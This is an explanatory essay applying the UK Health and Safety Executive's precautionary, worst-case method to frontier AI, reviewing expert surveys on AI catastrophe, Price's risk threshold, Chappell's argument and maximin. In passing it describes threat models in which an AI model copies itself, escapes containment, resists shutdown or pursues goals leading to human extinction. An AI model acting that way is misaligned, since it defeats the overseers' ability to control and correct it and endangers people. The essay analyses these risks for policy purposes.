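# Defining a plausible worst case for frontier AI under the Health and Safety Executive's approach to precaution

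## How the Health and Safety Executive reasons from a worst case

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates risks to people from work in Great Britain. For most of these risks, accident records or engineering knowledge show roughly how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Other risks lack that evidence. For example, a new chemical might cause cancer in the people who handle it, but nobody has yet shown that it does, and proof may take decades. In such cases, HSE assumes a credible bad outcome, assesses the risk as though that assumption had been proven, and sets controls to match.

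Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments and developers must decide how tightly to control these models while specialists disagree about whether they could cause a catastrophe. They could use HSE's method to decide, but they would have to settle on a plausible worst case, meaning the most severe scenario that, by HSE's test, there is good reason to believe could happen. The phrase "plausible worst case" is not HSE's own.

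The method comes from HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), usually shortened to R2P2. R2P2 extended a framework HSE first published in 1988 for nuclear power stations to workplace risks in general. HSE wrote it to explain its own decisions as a regulator, not to tell employers what to do. It welcomed employers copying the approach only if they allowed for the difference in context.

That proviso applies more strongly to AI. R2P2 concerns risks from work activities to workers and the public around them, and HSE did not write it with AI models in mind. Applying its method to frontier AI is an analogy, and implies nothing about HSE's legal powers over AI companies. The analogy is also imperfect. On nuclear power, HSE considered only what safeguards a station should have and left Parliament to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks, whereas the debate over frontier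 AI usually takes up both questions together.

### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

HSE distinguishes between a hazard and a risk, though in everyday speech they are much the same thing. A hazard is the potential for harm that lies in the intrinsic properties or disposition of something, and a risk is the chance that the hazard will adversely affect someone, or something people value, in a stated way. Where to locate the hazard is partly a matter of convenience. For a store of flammable liquid, HSE prefers to start from the storage, though one could argue that the true hazard is the liquid. Starting from the storage leads directly to things an employer can do, such as keeping less of the liquid, switching to a safer one or storing it better. An assessment of a frontier model could similarly start from what the model can do or from how a company guards and releases it.

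The choice of controls normally depends on both likelihood and consequence, but HSE may look at the consequences alone where they are particularly serious or the likelihood is very uncertain. It is then in effect regulating the hazard and not the risk. Some critics objected that the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 mentions risks and never hazards. HSE replied by citing a 1993 case against the trustees of the Science Museum, in which the Court of Appeal held that "risks" in section 3 of the Act meant a possibility of danger, and that prosecutors need not show actual danger. HSE concluded that employers must properly address anything in their undertaking that presents such a possibility. Taken literally, this duty would have no limit, so HSE expects employers to consider only hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm. Whether they should consider a foreseeable but unlikely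 event, such as an earthquake, depends on how much harm it would do.

HSE also distinguishes uncertainty from ignorance, which matters a good deal for AI. Under uncertainty, the assessor knows which factors influence the outcome, but not precisely what the adverse effects would be or how likely they are. Ignorance means being unaware of some of the factors. Calculation cannot fix this, because nobody can put a range on a variable they haven't thought of. To reduce ignorance, HSE involves many disciplines and communities of interest in describing the problem, and shares its thinking with outsiders early.

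HSE divides uncertainty itself into three kinds:

- Knowledge uncertainty comes from thin data, such as sparse statistics or random errors in experiments. Statisticians can express it with confidence limits. A sensitivity analysis, in which the assessor varies the inputs to see how far the answer moves, then shows which gaps matter most and where further research would help.
- Modelling uncertainty concerns whether the assessor has represented the harmful process correctly. HSE's example is a crack growing in the wall of a pressure vessel. An engineer who wants to predict the failure must assume how the material and its history of stress affect the crack's growth, and every one of those assumptions is open to question.
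- Limited predictability arises where outcomes are very sensitive to starting conditions, so that systems which begin in nominally the same state finish in different ones.

HSE says that peer review and openness to rival hypotheses are the main safeguards against modelling uncertainty, but that the hardest problems come when nobody can test the rival hypotheses rigorously. The result then rests entirely on expert judgement, and confidence in it depends on the procedures for selecting the experts and managing their bias.

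Catastrophe from frontier AI looks mostly like a problem of this sort. There is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to compute a frequency, so collecting more ordinary data would not help an assessor much. The dispute is over which account of how a model might cause a disaster, if any, is correct.

### When precaution applies

The precautionary principle is the rule that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to withhold action against serious harm. Its best-known wording, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, concerns environmental damage and speaks of cost-effective measures, but British regulators apply it to human health as well. HSE invokes it where two conditions hold together:

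1. There is good reason, from empirical evidence or a plausible causal hypothesis, to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the likelihood is remote.
2. The scientific information on consequences and likelihood is so uncertain that nobody can evaluate the conjectured outcomes with enough confidence to continue with an ordinary risk assessment.

A remote chance of harm is enough to meet the first condition, provided there is some basis for suspecting it, such as a resemblance to a known danger or a sound theory of how the harm would come about.

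The second condition is easier to overlook, and it makes the principle narrower than caution in general. *The Precautionary Principle* (2002) gives the clearest account of why. It is a policy paper from the Interdepartmental Liaison Group on Risk Assessment (ILGRA), which worked to make risk assessment consistent across British government. ILGRA uses the example of a large chemical works that handles well-understood flammable or toxic products. Regulators treat the works with great caution because an accident could be severe, the neighbours bear the risk and people dread such accidents. But regulators can estimate the risk, so the precautionary principle does not apply. ILGRA contrasts the works with bovine spongiform encephalopathy ("mad cow disease") and genetic modification, where even the best available science could not then definitively establish the nature and extent of the risk.

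The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which scrutinises the evidence behind proposed regulations, later interpreted the second condition even more strictly. Its guidance on using the precautionary principle (2020) warned that a careless reader could take the two conditions to justify almost any intervention for which the evidence is poor. In the RPC's view, a department must show not only that the evidence is weak, but also that it is unlikely to permit a proper assessment before it is too late to intervene effectively. The department should also make every effort to reduce the uncertainty before it relies on precaution. For frontier AI, this would rule out an appeal to precaution from someone who had not run the available tests.

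Official wordings also differ on how grave the harm must be. HSE requires serious harm, while ILGRA requires only harmful effects, judged by factors such as severity, irreversibility and the number of people affected. The UK Government's *The principles of managing risks to the public* refers to irreversible harm. The difference hardly matters for the extreme AI scenarios, since human extinction meets every definition. It would matter for a costly cyberattack from which the victims recover within a month.

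One of HSE's working rules is relevant to both conditions. HSE does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, although it accepts that repeated thorough searches that find nothing may suggest there is none.

### Credible scenarios

Risk assessment needs a likelihood and a consequence, but when both conditions hold, the evidence doesn't support a confident estimate of either. HSE's answer, in paragraph 93 of R2P2, is to construct credible scenarios of how the hazard could be realised. Each scenario includes assumptions about likelihood and consequence that replace the missing evidence, so the rest of the assessment can continue by conventional techniques.

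The scenario should be more pessimistic when more is unknown. HSE describes a range from a "most likely" worst case to a "worst case possible". When uncertainty is modest, the assessor asks what the bad outcome would most probably look like. As uncertainty grows, the assessor assumes something closer to the worst outcome that could happen at all.

HSE's one worked example is a chemical suspected of causing cancer. Because nobody can say with confidence whether it does, HSE assumes that exposure will cause cancer and immediately places the chemical under a very stringent control regime. The passage does not describe the regime, but R2P2 explains elsewhere how exposure limits worked at the time. When a substance might cause cancer and scientists could not reliably identify a threshold of exposure, the authorities normally set a maximum exposure limit. They based the limit on what good occupational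 hygiene could achieve, taking economic and social factors into account. Assuming the worst about a substance therefore did not automatically mean banning it.

HSE concedes that an assessment built on scenarios is narrower than a full one. It thinks this need not be a serious limitation, provided the assessor chooses scenarios carefully to reflect what could happen in reality.

ILGRA has more to say about the choosing. Officials would normally draw up several alternative scenarios, including where possible both the most likely one and the worst, and then exercise judgement about which should form the basis of the decision. Their assumptions should lean towards precaution, and in practice this means giving more weight to consequences than to likelihood, particularly where the consequences are irreversible. But the principles of good regulation should moderate the lean, above all the requirements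 that action be proportionate and that similar cases receive similar treatment. (UK civil emergency planning has a cousin of this device in the reasonable worst-case scenario, a single severe but credible scenario for each risk.)

The regulator uses the scenario to identify what to guard against, and decides separately how much protection to demand. For employers, that second decision depends on a general duty in British safety law to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable. HSE tells its inspectors, relying on the 1949 case of *Edwards v National Coal Board*, that an employer may refuse a safety measure as too burdensome only if the money, time or trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

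### The 2002 grid

ILGRA also drew the method as a grid, with uncertainty about consequences increasing from left to right and uncertainty about likelihood increasing from top to bottom. The regions have no sharp boundaries, but the advice is roughly as follows.

| | Consequences fairly certain | Consequences uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood fairly certain** | Use conventional risk assessment | Consider putative consequences |
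| **Likelihood uncertain** | Put greater emphasis on consequences | Rely on past experience of the generic hazard; at the far corner, ignorance |

In the top left, an assessor can establish both quantities and check that they are robust. Interested parties generally accept the resulting estimate as valid, and the precautionary principle is irrelevant.

Towards the right, the assessor may know roughly how often something will happen without knowing its consequences. A laboratory might have good figures for how often its containment fails but very little idea of how an escaped organism would behave. ILGRA advises assessors to posit credible consequences and assess those.

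Towards the bottom, by contrast, the harm is familiar but its likelihood is uncertain, and the assessor assumes that the hazard will be realised. A suspected carcinogen fits here because doctors know what cancer does to people but not whether the chemical causes it.

Where both quantities are uncertain, ILGRA advises assessors to rely on experience with the broader class of hazard. The grid offers no technique for the corner beyond that, marked "ignorance", where only HSE's remedies of wide consultation and openness remain.

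Different AI harms would fall in different parts of the grid. Epidemiologists can say a fair amount about what an outbreak of a known pathogen would do, but the chance that a model's help would be decisive in spreading it is unclear. This harm therefore belongs towards the bottom left, where the advice is to concentrate on consequences. A model that acts against its operators' wishes is harder to place, because both the likelihood and the eventual damage are disputed. The advice for such cases is to consult experience of the generic hazard, but it is far from obvious which broader class of hazard this one belongs to. Earlier AI models, ordinary software and automated industrial plant have quite different accident records, so an assessor could reach a mild or an alarming conclusion depending on which they chose.

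None of this compels a regulator to act in a particular way. Science for Environment Policy's *The precautionary principle* (2017), a briefing produced for the European Commission, uses the grid to illustrate what it calls an enabling principle. It cites research suggesting that Swedish policymakers may regard precaution as compulsory, while British policymakers are more inclined to see it as permitting action. ILGRA treats an outright ban as a last resort and wants officials to keep precautionary decisions under active review, so that they can change them when better information arrives.

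Invoking the principle changes who has to produce the evidence. ILGRA presumes that whoever creates the hazard should at least supply the information needed for the decision. How much further the burden shifts varies between regimes. Applicants for British nuclear licences assessed the risk and the regulator challenged the result. For pesticides, the applicant supplied the scientific evidence and the regulator assessed the risk. Either arrangement could be used for AI developers, but the two would give them very different degrees of influence over how the worst case is defined.

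### What HSE left open

HSE ties the severity of the scenario to the degree of uncertainty but gives no way to measure it. Two competent assessors with the same evidence could therefore stop at different points between the "most likely" worst case and the "worst case possible", and R2P2 would give neither of them grounds to correct the other. ILGRA's appeal to proportionality is of limited help, because judging whether a control is proportionate requires some idea of the size of the risk, which the scenario was supposed to provide.

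This difficulty is easy to miss in the carcinogen example. The unknown is a yes-or-no question, the number of people exposed limits the harm, and HSE could apply an existing system of controls once it had made its assumption. A general-purpose model has many possible uses and no apparent comparable limit on harm, so "worst case possible" could mean almost anything when applied to one.

There is also some doubt about what the requirement of good reason applies to. In R2P2 it is a condition for invoking precaution. HSE says only that the scenarios that follow should be credible and reflect what could happen in reality. On a loose reading, good reason to fear some serious harm from a model would allow much worse scenarios that have no such support of their own. On a stricter reading, which the term "plausible worst case" assumes, there must be good reason to fear the chosen scenario itself.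 The stricter reading seems better, since otherwise the requirement would do very little to limit the choice of scenario, but it goes a step beyond HSE's wording.

Experts may also disagree. HSE asks for sound procedures in selecting them, and it involves interested parties throughout in the hope of consensus. Where deep-rooted beliefs make consensus impossible, it leaves the final decision to ministers or to the Health and Safety Commission, the body that then oversaw HSE. This settles who decides, but not how they should decide when well-qualified and fairly chosen experts give wildly different answers. They might treat the disagreement as a sign of great uncertainty and move towards the worst case possible, but then a small group of persistent dissenters could set the controls for everyone. They might instead adopt the middle view, but they would risk discarding the remote but serious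 harms for which HSE wrote its first condition.

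## How far experts disagree about AI catastrophe

Public estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe run from almost nothing to near certainty. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, thinks such a disaster is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Elon Musk has put the chance at around 20%, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, at 10% to 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, at 10% to 20%. Hinton added that anyone who offers such a number is only reporting a gut feeling, and some critics conclude that these numbers should not inform policy.

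Some of these people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Answers within a survey are easier to compare because everyone answers the same question, but the questions differ between surveys. Estimates differ because people vary in what they count as a catastrophe, how far ahead they look, how fast they expect AI to improve, and how hard they think it is for anything to change the world drastically.

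The reason experts disagree matters because HSE's second condition for precaution is that the science is too uncertain for an ordinary risk assessment. If two experts differ only because they have different events or dates in mind, their disagreement is not evidence of such uncertainty.

### What counts as a catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The project, based largely at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.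 For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030.

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if nobody adds new safeguards. AI models with dangerous capabilities came highest at 21.5%, just ahead of weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures, both figures fell to 12%, and no risk fell below 5%.

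The definition of catastrophe was broad, covering any outcome that caused more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000. A loss of $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of the world's annual economic output, and it need not involve any deaths. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. The estimated chance of catastrophe from environmental harm was still 12% with the pragmatic measures, and the experts' comments on this risk concerned things like the energy that large models use.

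Readers can therefore infer very little about extinction from the 21.5%. They also cannot tell how much of it concerns deaths and how much concerns money, because the experts gave a single distribution per risk to cover ten areas of harm. An expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no suitable level to assign it to, because the "severe" level stopped at $10 billion.

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining their results into a single probability of catastrophe, because they never asked for one and the outcomes are probably correlated. If the risks were independent, eighteen of them at 10% each would make at least one catastrophe about 85% likely by 2030. Some of the categories also overlap. For example, an AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both of the top two.

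The study's main weakness is its panel of experts, who specialise in AI risk and have no record as forecasters, and some of whom nominated themselves. Of the 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. People who worry about a risk are more likely to study it and to answer questions about it, so the panel may well be more concerned than experts generally. The published figures are also averages, which a few very high answers can pull up. If nine people say 1% and the tenth says 90%, the average is almost 10% but the median is 1%.

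An Australian survey used a far lower threshold. *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article on the Australian security-policy website The Strategist, puts the likelihood of losing control over an AI system within five years at 10% to 20%. The figure comes from the *Australian AI Legislation Stress Test*, a survey of 64 experts that Greg Sadler and colleagues published in August 2025 through the charity Good Ancestors, using a method borrowed from the UK's national risk assessment. The experts judged how likely it was that an AI developer would lose control of a model, for instance because it copied itself or escaped containment, and that this would cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia, which began at about nine deaths or A$20 million. On the MIT scale, an event of that size would rank as "substantial", two levels below catastrophic.

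The Australian experts judged separately how bad the harm would be if it happened. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a later submission to the Australian government, reports that 54% expected more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in losses, and that 18% thought harm from loss of control more likely than not. The 18% is a share of experts, but it is easy to mistake for the probability itself because it falls within the 10% to 20% range. The panel was small, and the charity behind it campaigns for AI regulation, but the bigger problem is that the 10% to 20% range loses its meaning when quoted without the threshold.

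### How far ahead people look

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people between June and October 2022 for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

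For one question, respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within a five-year period. The median estimate was much higher for later dates.

| AI catastrophe by | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' estimate as a multiple of superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | about 7 |
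| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | about 6 |

The experts' estimate for 2100 was about 34 times their estimate for 2030, though the event was the same. A five-year figure and a figure for the century will therefore differ hugely even when the people giving them agree completely. AI Impacts, a think tank in California, asked 2,778 published AI researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction, but gave no date. The average answer was 5%, according to IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024), and nobody can convert that into a chance by 2030.

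Differences in definition and date largely explain why the MIT panel's figures look so high. Saeri and colleagues point out that the tournament's estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%, and that its definition of catastrophe required 800 times as many deaths as the panel's.

The multiple in the last column is smaller for later dates, which suggests that some of the disagreement is about when a catastrophe would come. This is weak evidence, because the 2030 multiple depends on a superforecaster median of one in ten thousand, and people can hardly tell such a chance from one in two thousand. The tournament is also dated, because the forecasters gave their answers before the public release of ChatGPT.

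### When everyone answers the same question

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up, published as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, to test whether the two camps would converge after thorough debate. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, all domain experts. Over eight weeks, they read background material, made forecasts, and debated online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

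They all estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the world's population stayed below 1 million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Either outcome would be far worse than a $100 billion loss.

| Median estimate for 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
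| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The concerned participants' estimates moved only slightly, and little of the change was due to the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

The organisers considered whether the two sides had simply misunderstood each other, or had not tried hard enough, and found moderate evidence against both explanations. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. What survived the discussion was disagreement on four points:

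- how long it will take for AI to surpass people by a wide margin in every relevant field;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
- whether killing every living person would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

The two groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and that rapid human extinction is therefore unlikely whatever the cause. The concerned participants started from the history of species, in which the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as when humans wiped out the large mammals of most continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for prediction.

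Both sides drew on experience of the generic hazard, as ILGRA advises, but they chose different classes of hazard. One side compared AI to new technologies, none of which has made humanity extinct, while the other compared it to more intelligent species, which have driven many other species extinct. Most of the gap between their estimates therefore existed before anyone had looked at a particular AI model.

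The groups came much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of outcomes that included extinction, a halving of the population, and very low human well-being because of AI. The organisers had both lengthened the period and widened the definition, so the result cannot show how much each change contributed. The definition alone can matter a good deal. One reader who commented on the institute's summary, and whose other probabilities were close to the concerned group's, thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

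Twenty-two people are too few to represent expert opinion, and the institute picked them because they disagreed. The concerned participants also came through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and through the effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common. The study therefore cannot be used to estimate how many experts hold each view, but it shows that well-informed people can still hold either view after discussing the same question at length.

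### How fast AI improves

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sorts opinion on AI into three camps, which it describes as disagreeing mainly about the pace and direction of development. One regards current AI as overhyped and likely to disappoint. Another treats it as a powerful but normal technology that will spread gradually, as electricity did. The third sees today's models as forerunners of autonomous systems that people may be unable to control. Views on pace affect estimates of the risk before 2100, because someone who expects AI to surpass people in 2030 must consider seventy years of danger, compared with ten for someone who expects it in 2090.

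The median expert expects slower AI progress than the leading developers do. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

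Some forecasts of the speed of AI progress can already be checked, unlike forecasts of catastrophe. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 short-term questions from the 2022 tournament were known. Superforecasters and domain experts had done about equally well across all subjects, but both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Language models scored considerably higher than they expected on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters underestimated progress the most.

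The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) takes recent test results as a sign that the median expert still substantially underestimates progress. Between the summer of 2025 and the survey of April and May 2026, the experts and superforecasters on the institute's panel both raised their expectations of AI's impact. Panel members also disagree widely. For one hard programming test, the median forecasts were low, but a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030.

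Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a separate survey in which the median forecasts for 2025 were almost exactly right on a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems and fairly close on two other tests. The bad miss, and a worrying one for a regulator, was on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges where AI beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points.

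The superforecasters, who gave the lowest estimates of catastrophe, were also the most surprised by AI's progress, so the sceptics should probably raise their estimates a little. But the two camps differed on more than the speed of progress. A sceptic could accept that AGI will arrive in 2030 and still think that it won't try to kill everyone, or that it couldn't.

The 2023 collaboration offers some evidence on how much speed matters. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether evaluators would find AI models capable of acting autonomously in certain ways, including resisting being shut down outside a controlled environment. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about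 21.5.

That is an average over the possible answers, and a surprising answer could have a larger effect. The institute illustrates this with a concerned participant whose estimate starts at 25% and who thinks there is a 20% chance that some reassuring event will happen by 2030. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The participant expects to learn little on average because the large fall is unlikely and the rise is small.

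The Forecasting Research Institute has since tried to separate disagreement about the speed of AI progress from disagreement about its danger. Its survey *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked the panel how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of the world's population, and many of its questions asked for estimates under stated scenarios of AI progress. Forecasters who accept the same scenario and still disagree must differ about something other than speed.

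### Whether the spread meets HSE's second condition

Expert opinion is only indirect evidence of the state of the science, and experts may agree without knowing very much. The MIT panel's figure for dangerous capabilities has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval describes how much the panel's average might have varied with a different sample of experts, so recruiting more experts would narrow it even if nobody learned anything new about AI.

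The lowest and highest estimates, 0.01% and 99.99%, measure different things. The lower is the superforecasters' estimate of the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2030. The higher is a single researcher's estimate of the chance of "doom", a word that people use in several senses. The two figures could differ widely even if the science were excellent, so it would be a mistake for an official to cite the spread as proof of scientific uncertainty.

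The 2023 collaboration is much better evidence because it fixed the definition and the date, and the two medians still differed by a factor of more than 160. The participants understood each other but had no observation that would settle the matter. HSE's term for this is modelling uncertainty. So the second condition looks satisfied for extinction or permanent collapse.

Individual experts are also unsure. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) separated disagreement between experts from each expert's uncertainty about their own forecast, and found that the two each made up about half of the total variation. Much of the uncertainty would therefore remain even if all the experts agreed on a central estimate. The forecasts covered AI progress and its effects in general, and experts are unlikely to be more certain about extinction than they are about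 AI test scores.

The RPC's stricter reading also requires that better evidence is unlikely to arrive in time. The search for cruxes supports this. In eight weeks, 22 people looked for questions that might narrow the disagreement, and one of the best they found was expected to close only a twentieth of the gap by 2030. Better questions may exist, and the institute has invited others to look for them. Even 2030 may be too late, because on the faster forecasts the dangerous models would already have arrived.

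For smaller harms the answer is less clear. Saeri and colleagues note that some of their 24 risks have precedents that can partly anchor an estimate, and give cybercrime as an example. To judge whether AI-assisted attacks could cost $100 billion, an assessor can start with the current cost of cybercrime and estimate how much AI would add. That rough estimate might be good enough for an ordinary assessment, in which case precaution in HSE's sense would not apply. The same panel disagreed more about misaligned AI and dangerous capabilities, which lack such precedents. The condition has to be applied to one hazard at a time, because "AI catastrophe" is too broad a category to pass or fail it as a whole.

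Where the condition is met, an assessor still can't determine from the surveys which probability to assume. The midpoint between the two groups in the collaboration is about 10%, which is typical of neither group. Some sceptics thought the choice mattered less than it seems. One called a 1% risk high, and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. But the sceptics' median was 0.12%, and it is much harder to argue that a government should treat that risk like one of 20%.

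## The case for letting catastrophe set the controls

If experts cannot agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is, a government could design its controls for that catastrophe without waiting for them to agree. Supporters argue that the harm would be so great that even a small chance of it justifies strong controls, and that nobody knows enough to call the chance negligible.

### How improbable a disaster must be before anyone can ignore it

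In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) proposed that the worse a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering an editorial in *Nature* that had dismissed talk of extinction as fearmongering and asked for serious discussion of the risks AI already poses. Price objected that the journal had neither the expertise nor the near-certainty needed for such a dismissal, but he did not claim that AI will cause extinction.

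The reason for the rule is that some mistakes do more harm than others. A hospital emergency room treats many people for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts make the opposite choice and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Wrongly dismissing a real danger from AI could kill eight billion people, so Price puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to dismiss it, including experts.

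Price also suggests how low the acceptable risk might be. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, though the agency's engineers thought the real figure was about 1 in 100. The *Challenger* explosion of 1986 killed seven people. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price prefers the example of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and he treats even that rate as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

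By this standard, the gap between the experts hardly matters. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration gave a median probability of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, which is 12,000 times Price's limit. The comparison is rough, because his figure is per flight and theirs covers most of a century. But their risk would have to be spread over about 12,000 launches for each one to meet his limit.

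Under Price's rule, the tolerable chance of a disaster shrinks as the number of deaths grows, but Price doesn't say how fast. He doesn't require it to shrink in strict proportion, which would turn NASA's target for seven astronauts into about one in 100 trillion for the whole of humanity. Nobody could show that any activity is that safe. Price also says only when a risk deserves serious attention, not what anyone should do about it.

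### The basic argument and its critics

Someone who accepts Price's rule still needs a reason to think that the risk from AI clears the bar. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell offers one in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the subtitle *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. The argument has four premises:

1. People will sooner or later build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years.
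2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive its arrival.
3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, there is a credible danger that people will gradually lose power over their own affairs.
4. Society should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment. A 1% chance, within a decade, of building something that humanity might not survive is such a risk.

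Chappell concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures, and leaves open what the measures should be.

Chappell's argument is hard to refute because it needs only the weak claim that nobody can be confident of survival. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out a longer version, which begins with the claim that superhuman AI systems would probably pursue goals, and then lists gaps in it that Chappell doesn't need to fill. The drawback is that his 1% is the chance of superintelligence, not of catastrophe. If superintelligence would kill everyone in one case out of ten, the chance of extinction falls to 0.1%, which is about what the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration already believed.

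The first critic to reply, an AI researcher who posts as fergusq, rejected the 1% in the first premise. Fergusq argued that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade starts far below 1%, and that current language models are no reason to raise it, because they cannot work out which abilities they lack and then learn them efficiently. Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated hopes for computing machines in 1843, a hundred years before anyone built a general-purpose digital computer. Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely to come in a decade of surprising progress, when some experts expect it soon, than in a decade picked at random. His argument seems stronger. To reject the premise, one must be more than 99% sure, and people who forecast AI progress have too often guessed low for anyone to be that sure.

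Another commenter complained that nobody can test such a claim. If ten years pass without superintelligence, a person who gave it a 2% chance and a person who gave it 1 in 50,000 can both say they were right. That is true, but it is as much a problem for the low estimate as for the high one.

The second premise also met resistance. One commenter put the risk of human extinction in the next ten years at one in ten million, and knew of no quantitative modelling that suggested a higher risk. Price took the same figure from aviation as his threshold, so meeting it requires about as much confidence that the risk is low as this commenter had.

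Fergusq also objects to the fourth premise, arguing that the risk is not neglected, because companies, universities and governments already spend heavily on AI safety, and that researchers cannot usefully study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist yet. Neglect matters to a charity deciding where its next pound will do most good, but other people's spending doesn't excuse a regulator from acting. The objection about research is harder to answer, because a control that does nothing to prevent the worst case isn't worth paying for, however bad that case is.

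### Maximin

A regulator who accepts all this still has to choose between policies. Maximin is the simplest rule for basing that choice on the worst case. The regulator finds the worst outcome of each policy, then picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

Suppose a government can let a developer deploy a new model now, or require costly safeguards first. It doesn't know whether the model is harmless, could do serious but recoverable damage, or could cause a catastrophe. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better.

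| | Model is harmless | Model could do serious damage | Model could cause a catastrophe | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 100 | 20 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Deploy with costly safeguards | 70 | 50 | −100 | −100 |

The worst outcome of deploying now is −1,000 and the worst outcome of deploying with safeguards is −100, so maximin picks the safeguards. Nothing else in the table affects the choice. If deploying a harmless model were worth 10,000 instead of 100, the rule would still pick the safeguards.

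The usual alternative to maximin is to weight each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the higher average. Suppose everyone agrees that the middle case has a 10% chance. Safeguards then have the higher average only if the chance of the catastrophic case is above roughly 2.6%. A government that used the sceptics' 0.12% would deploy now, and one that used the concerned group's 20% would require safeguards. Under maximin, both would make the same choice, which is its main attraction when experts disagree so widely.

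The rule doesn't always favour caution, though. If the safeguards would fail completely in the catastrophic case and still cost something, the bottom row might end at −1,010, and maximin would then favour deploying now. The result also depends on which options are included. If the government could also forbid deployment, at a cost of 50 in every case, maximin would favour the ban.

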